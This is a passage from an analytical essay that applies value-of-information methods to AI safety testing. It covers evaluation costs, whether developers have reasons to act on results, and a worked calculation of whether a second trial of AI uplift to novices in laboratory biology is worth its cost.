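A particular ability can still change quickly. In August 2026, nobody had solved any of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's test of open mathematical questions associated with Paul Erdős. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Better models don't explain all of the change, because some solutions came from larger budgets or other methods. Even so, a developer who relied on the August results in November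 would have been badly out of date.

An analyst who borrowed health economics' five-year horizon for a model that is in use for 18 weeks would overstate EVSI by a factor of about 14. Counting only the current model would understate EVSI if the results also apply to later models. Researchers could estimate the correlation between successive models' results by running the same tests on each.

### What testing costs

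The budget for a clinical trial lists staff, sites and participants. AI evaluators publish their costs less often, but Epoch AI has done so for FrontierMath Erdős. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of a full run at roughly $20,000. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in that run and the other four models solved none. Astra raised its total to five in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and the computing for all the attempts cost more than $220,000.

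The three additional problems show why the choice of budget matters. Every successful attempt cost between $363 and $1,384, so the $300 limit would have stopped every one of those attempts. Repeating the standard run many times would probably not have found these solutions.

Successful attempts are also a poor guide to the cost of a testing programme. Astra's successes together cost less than $5,400, under 3% of the total, and most of the money went on failed attempts. An evaluator can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed, so the budget has to cover every attempt.

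| Item | Published cost | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model's run on FrontierMath Erdős | About $20,000 | Choosing and preparing the problems |
| All of Astra's attempts on the same problems | Over $220,000 | Staff time |
| An expert in the malware pilot | $200 for a two-hour workshop | Organising the panel and analysing the results |
| Human raters for micro1's interviewing agent | $7,806 a month | Engineers' time |

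Epoch AI measures spending at the prices developers charge customers. A developer that tests its own model may pay less, but if it is short of computing power, it also loses revenue it could have earned from customers. For another collection of unsolved problems, the main cost is paying mathematicians to write the problems and the programs that check the answers.

Prices are harder to find for uplift trials and for human baselines, in which people attempt the same tasks for comparison. The malware pilot's low cost is not a good guide to either, because its $200 paid for two hours from each expert. Murray and colleagues listed the short deliberation time as a limitation.

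Delay may be the largest cost. Suppose the regulator's realistic test costs €1 million and takes six weeks, and the model would be in service for 18 weeks. The model's benefits are worth €2 million a week, and both harm and the cost of safeguards build up evenly. A dangerous model would again cause €50 million of harm over the full 18 weeks.

| During the six-week test | Net gain compared with release and no test |
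| --- | --- |
| Release with ordinary safeguards | €1.4m |
| Release with stronger safeguards | €0.4m |
| No release | −€8.9m |

The first two rows resemble "approval with research", and the last is close to "only in research". Holding the model back avoids about €1.7 million of expected harm but loses €12 million of benefits. The ranking would change if the developer planned to publish the weights, because it couldn't add safeguards after a bad result. The ranking would also change if much of the harm could come from one irreversible event during those six weeks.

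Costs don't enter EVSI, but leaving some of them out makes ENBS too high. A developer will run too many slow tests if it counts only computing costs, and too few if it counts the revenue it loses from the delay but ignores the harm avoided by waiting.

### Who acts on the result, and who gains

The standard calculation in health economics assumes that doctors will follow the evidence, but in AI the developer normally decides whether to act on a result. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that companies often set the scope of outside testing themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on what auditors find. If the regulator's realistic test is worth €3.6 million when someone is certain to act on the result and nothing when no one will, it covers its €1 million cost only if the chance of action is at least 28%.

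Many developers' safety frameworks use if-then rules, under which a certain score triggers certain safeguards. A firm rule makes the response easy to predict, which simplifies an EVSI calculation. But Murray and colleagues criticise this approach because it never measures the risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

Forecasters have also recorded in advance how they would respond to a result. Active Site, an organisation running a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology, asked for forecasts of the result and of how biological risk estimates would change with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of risk forecasts was notably narrower afterwards. Because the forecasters saw one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, it is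 unclear how much of the change came from the trial. An EVSI calculation also requires a prediction of the decision that would follow the result, which a revised risk forecast does not provide.

A test that is worth buying for the public may have no value to the developer who would have to pay for it. In the regulator example, suppose the developer makes the decision and bears €6 million of the €8 million cost of stronger safeguards, while users bear the rest. If the developer also bears only 10% of the harm, a dangerous model costs it €5 million. It would not spend €6 million to avoid a €5 million loss, whatever the test showed, so its EVSI is zero.

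| Share of the harm the developer bears | Would it act on a bad result? | Would it pay €1m for the test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 18% | No | No |
| 18% to 39% | Yes | No |
| Above 39% | Yes | Yes |

A government or charity could solve the problem in the middle row by paying for the test. In the first row, paying would achieve nothing unless someone also required the developer to act.

Such a requirement creates a new difficulty, because information can harm a decision-maker who has to respond to it in a set way, though not one who is free to ignore it. If a regulator demanded stronger safeguards after every bad result, a developer that bears 10% of the harm would lose about €0.4 million on average by taking the test, even if the test were free. The developer would then have a reason to avoid testing or to choose a test that is easy to pass.

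SecureBio proposes that the US government require independent biological evaluations for any model it buys or deploys, and protect developers from liability if they submit to testing and address the risks it finds. The requirement to address risks is important because protection from liability reduces the share of the harm that a developer bears. If testing alone earned that protection, a developer in the middle row might move to the first and stop acting on results.

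An analyst who assumes that developers will always act overestimates EVSI, and one who counts only the developer's own gains will usually underestimate it for everyone else. The table below sorts the inputs by how an analyst could obtain them.

| Input | How to obtain it | Effect of an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of computing, raters and participants | Measurable | ENBS is too high if the analyst leaves costs out |
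| Length of the test and of the model's service | Measurable afterwards, forecast beforehand | EVSI is too high if the test takes longer, or the service life is shorter, than assumed |
| How far results carry over to later models | Elicitable now, measurable by repeating tests | EVSI is too low if the analyst ignores carry-over |
| Chance and size of harm | Elicitable | Overconfidence usually makes EVSI too low, and other errors can push it either way |
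| Chance that someone acts on the result | Elicitable, or fixed by a binding rule | EVSI is too high if the analyst assumes action |
| Value of harm and of lost benefits | Value judgement | EVSI is highest near the break-even point and falls on either side |
| Whose gains and losses count | Value judgement | A test worth buying for the public can look worthless |

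## Worked calculation: a second biology uplift trial

In the summer of 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks. Together, the tasks imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials.

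The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the then-leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the trial provides little evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

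They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.42 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is the better starting point for a value-of-information calculation because it uses far more of the data.

### The decision and the prior

Suppose a developer can release a new model as it is or with an extra safeguard, such as a stricter filter on biology questions. Let R be the model's uplift, expressed as a ratio of success rates, and R* the break-even uplift. The safeguard's net benefit compared with releasing the model without it is:

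K(ln R − ln R*)

K is the money value of one unit of ln R, the natural logarithm of uplift. An increase of one unit means uplift is multiplied by about 2.7. The formula assumes that a rise in uplift from 1 to 2 does as much harm as a rise from 2 to 4, which is convenient but may well be wrong.

On the logarithmic scale, the published interval runs from −0.30 to 0.96. Dividing its width by 3.92, the width of a 95% interval in standard deviations, gives a standard deviation of 0.3225. The midpoint corresponds to an uplift of about 1.4. The other assumptions are:

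- The developer is risk-neutral and will follow the result.
- ln R has a normal prior with mean ln 1.4 and standard deviation 0.3225.
- The second trial is unbiased and exactly as precise as the first, so its sampling variance equals the prior variance.
- The result arrives in time to inform the whole period that K covers.
- The trial costs $1.9 million.

The last figure is the cost of the first trial, according to a METR post by someone who helped run the trial. According to the post, a team of four worked on it for over a year, and finding such people is a bigger obstacle than money.

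### What a second trial is worth

With R* at 1.5, the developer should release without the safeguard for now, since 1.4 is below 1.5. This decision has a 42% chance of being wrong. The normal formula from the theory section gives an EVPI of 0.097K and, for the second trial, an EVSI of 0.061K. The trial is worth running if K exceeds about 16.5 times its cost.

| Break-even uplift | Prior standard deviation | Chance the trial changes the choice | EVPI | EVSI | K needed to cover $1.9m |
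| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.3225 | 38% | 0.097K | 0.061K | $31m |
| 2 | 0.3225 | 6% | 0.022K | 0.0058K | $330m |
| 3 | 0.3225 | 0.04% | 0.00098K | 0.000025K | $77bn |
| 1.5 | 0.645 | 45% | 0.224K | 0.197K | $9.6m |
| 2 | 0.645 | 27% | 0.117K | 0.094K | $20m |
| 3 | 0.645 | 9% | 0.038K | 0.025K | $76m |

Moving R* from 1.5 to 3 multiplies the required K by about 2,500, because the second trial would have to find a much larger uplift for the developer to add the safeguard. The developer gives the new trial and the prior equal weight, so at an R* of 1.5 it would add the safeguard if the trial found an uplift above 1.6. At an R* of 3, the trial would have to find an uplift above 6.4, which is almost impossible under this prior.

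The last three rows double the prior's standard deviation and keep the trial's precision the same. The developer then gives the new result four times as much weight as the prior, and at an R* of 3 an observed uplift of 3.6 would be enough. The required K falls from $77 billion to $76 million.

### How wide the prior should be

The published interval is for models from mid-2025. A second trial would test newer models, so the prior has to allow for how much uplift has changed since then. Doubling the standard deviation amounts to being 95% sure that the new models' uplift is between one third and three times that of the old models.

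That range looks reasonable to me, given what has since come out about why the first trial found so little.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the five tasks, which included a planning step that needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. The re-examination found that only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, but models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

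If all 60 people who got as far as planning had received good advice and then succeeded as often as those 29, roughly 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The uplift on that task would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan despite bad advice may have been more capable than the rest.

Forecasters expected much less when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them, after they knew the first result, how a repeat in 2026 would turn out. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, barely above the 6.6% who did so without AI in 2025. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range shows how closely the forecasters' best guesses agreed, not how uncertain each forecaster was. An analyst who used it as the prior would conclude that a second trial is worthless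 at any R* in the table, even if each forecaster thought their own guess could easily be wrong. Before the first trial, their median forecast for the AI group had been 27%, and the result was 5.2%.

If newer models help more, the prior's mean should rise too. With a mean uplift of 2 and the wider standard deviation, the K needed at an R* of 3 falls again, from $76 million to $23 million. At an R* of 1.5, the K needed rises from $9.6 million to $17 million, because the developer would now add the safeguard without a trial and has less to learn from one.

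### What one must believe about harm

Nobody knows K, but reading the table from right to left shows how large it must be for the trial to be worth buying. With the original prior and an R* of 1.5, someone who thinks the trial is worth buying must believe that K is at least $31 million. They can then judge whether $31 million is a lot.

The same forecasters' estimates give a rough answer. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. It rose to 0.7% in a hypothetical where a repeat trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. That fivefold uplift is 1.61 units on the logarithmic scale, so each unit adds about 0.25 percentage points. If an outbreak costs $1 trillion, which is also the cost of 100,000 deaths at $10 million each, one unit of log uplift has an expected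 cost of about $2.5 billion a year.

A single developer's safeguard would remove only part of that loss. To reach a K of $31 million, it would have to remove about 1.3% of the added risk for a year, or 3.6% if the model is in service for 18 weeks. I find a reduction of that size easy to believe for a widely used model. At an R* of 3 with the original prior, K would have to be $77 billion, about 31 times the whole annual loss, so no safeguard could be effective enough to justify the trial. With the wider prior at the same R*, a safeguard would have to remove 3% of the added risk for a year.

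The $2.5 billion figure could be too low or too high. It uses the smallest outbreak that meets the definition and a median forecast, both of which tend to make it too low. It could be too high because the forecasters were saying what they would conclude from a striking trial result, and some of the added risk they had in mind may come from other AI abilities that would have improved at the same time, which a filter on one model would not address.

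The table doesn't show that K and R* are linked through the safeguard's cost. If uplift is 1, the model adds no risk and the safeguard prevents nothing, so the safeguard's net benefit is minus its cost. The cost must therefore equal K ln R*. In the first row, where K is $31 million, the cost is about $13 million. A developer who knows the cost can't choose K and R* independently, since a higher K means a lower R*.

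### Relaxing the assumptions

The base case for the next table has a K of $100 million, an R* of 1.5 and the original prior, which together imply that the safeguard costs about $41 million. Each row differs from this case only in the way described.

| Change | EVSI | Does it cover $1.9m? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $6.1m | Yes |
| The second trial reports only its main outcome | $3.2m | Yes |
| The prior comes from the estimate for the three core tasks | $2.9m | Yes |
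| Both trials share a bias of unknown direction | $6.1m | Yes |
| Both trials understate real uplift by a factor of 1.5 | $0.7m | No |
| The result arrives late and informs only the next model | $1.9m | Just |
| Uplift causes half as much harm | $0.08m | No |
| Harm is proportional to uplift, not to its logarithm | $10m | Yes |
| R* is 3 | $2,500 | No |
| R* is 3 and the prior is twice as wide | $2.5m | Yes |

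The second and third rows show the effect of using different published numbers. The main outcome has a standard deviation of 0.61 on the logarithmic scale, nearly twice that of the pooled estimate, so a trial that reported only the main outcome would be worth about half as much. Hong and colleagues' pooled model also gives an estimate of 1.32 for completing the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A prior based on that estimate is further below the break-even point, which also halves the value. Neither choice changes the answer here, though either would if K were $50 million.

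The trial could overestimate or underestimate real uplift. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project, so they may have succeeded more often than a novice would alone. But 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work, and METR notes that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well.

An unknown bias lowered EVSI in the earlier section on test bias, but it does not here, because the prior comes from a trial with the same design and therefore the same bias. The developer would still learn as much from a repeat about what such trials measure, but nothing about the gap between the trial and the real world. If that gap also had a standard deviation of 0.3225, EVPI would rise from $9.7 million to $15 million, while the EVSI of a repeat would stay at $6.1 million. The extra money should go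 toward changing the design, for example by training the participants for much longer.

A bias in a known direction matters more. If real uplift is 1.5 times what the trials measure, the developer's best estimate becomes 2.1, and it should add the safeguard at once. The second trial is then no longer worth its cost, because the choice is already fairly clear.

The first trial's paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session on 22 August 2025. Four frontier models came out while the trial was running. The lag is longer in medicine, where *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial of a language model tested a model released 21 months earlier.

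If the result informs only the next model, whose uplift correlates at 0.5 with this model's, the trial is worth $1.9 million, almost exactly its cost. With an R* of 3 and the wider prior, the same delay cuts the trial's value from $2.5 million to about $37,000. METR's answer is to run trials about twice a year on several models at once, and to tighten safeguards after release if a result is bad. According to the post, that works only when the developer can still change the safeguards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

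A quick written test would give results in time, but it may measure something quite different. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* reports that AI multiplied novices' accuracy on written biology tasks by 4.16 in a separate study, but points out that accuracy was still low, rising from about 5% to 17%. The gap between 4.16 and 1.4 is more than three of the prior's standard deviations. If a written test's unknown bias is typically that large, the test would be worth about $1.2 million in the starting case, even with unlimited participants. That is less than the late trial is worth, but a written test could easily cost much less than $1.9 million, and might then be the better purchase.

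**Uplift that does not become harm.** Making a virus is only one part of causing an outbreak, so the forecasters thought a fivefold uplift would only roughly double the risk. After learning that the trial had found no significant uplift, 30 of the 65 who answered again left their risk estimates unchanged.

If uplift causes half as much harm, the trial loses almost 99% of its value. Halving K while the safeguard still costs $41 million raises R* from 1.5 to 2.25, and the trial is then unlikely to find enough uplift to justify the safeguard. With a safeguard at that price, the trial is worth its cost only if K is at least about $76 million. With the wider prior, halving the harm would reduce the trial's value from $20 million to $3.3 million, so the trial would still be worth its cost.

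The forecasts don't fit the logarithmic formula well. The forecast risk was 0.7% at an uplift of 5, and the median was 1.3% at an uplift of 10, where half the AI group succeeds. Risk therefore rises by 0.25 percentage points per unit of ln R up to an uplift of 5, and by 0.87 points between 5 and 10. Per unit of R, it rises by 0.10 and then 0.12 points, so harm looks roughly proportional to uplift. If the calculation assumes proportional harm, with the same safeguard cost and an R* of 1.5, the trial's value rises to $10 million. With an R* of 3 and the original prior, the trial is still not worth its cost.

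The second trial is worth far more if harm jumps suddenly at a threshold. Suppose that uplift does no damage up to 3 and $10 billion of damage above it, which is the expected cost of a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a $1 trillion outbreak, and that a $100 million safeguard would prevent all of it. The original prior gives a 0.9% chance of an uplift above 3, so the expected damage is $91 million and the developer would narrowly decide against the safeguard. The second trial is now worth about $65 million, compared with $2,500 in the row where R* is 3. The safeguard is justified once the chance of an uplift above 3 exceeds 1%, whereas before the developer had to believe that uplift was probably above 3. However, that chance depends on the far tail of the prior, and data from 153 participants can't test the assumption that the tail follows a normal curve.

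**A developer that has already decided.** Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. A risk-neutral developer that adds a safeguard at an expected uplift of 1.4 must have an R* below 1.4. If its R* is 1.1, the second trial is worth 0.017K, or $1.7 million at a K of $100 million, all from the chance that the developer would remove the safeguard. For that to happen, the trial would have to find an uplift below 0.86, meaning that AI made novices noticeably worse. I doubt that any developer would drop a biological safeguard because of that result, and if none would, the trial is worth nothing to this decision, whatever K is.
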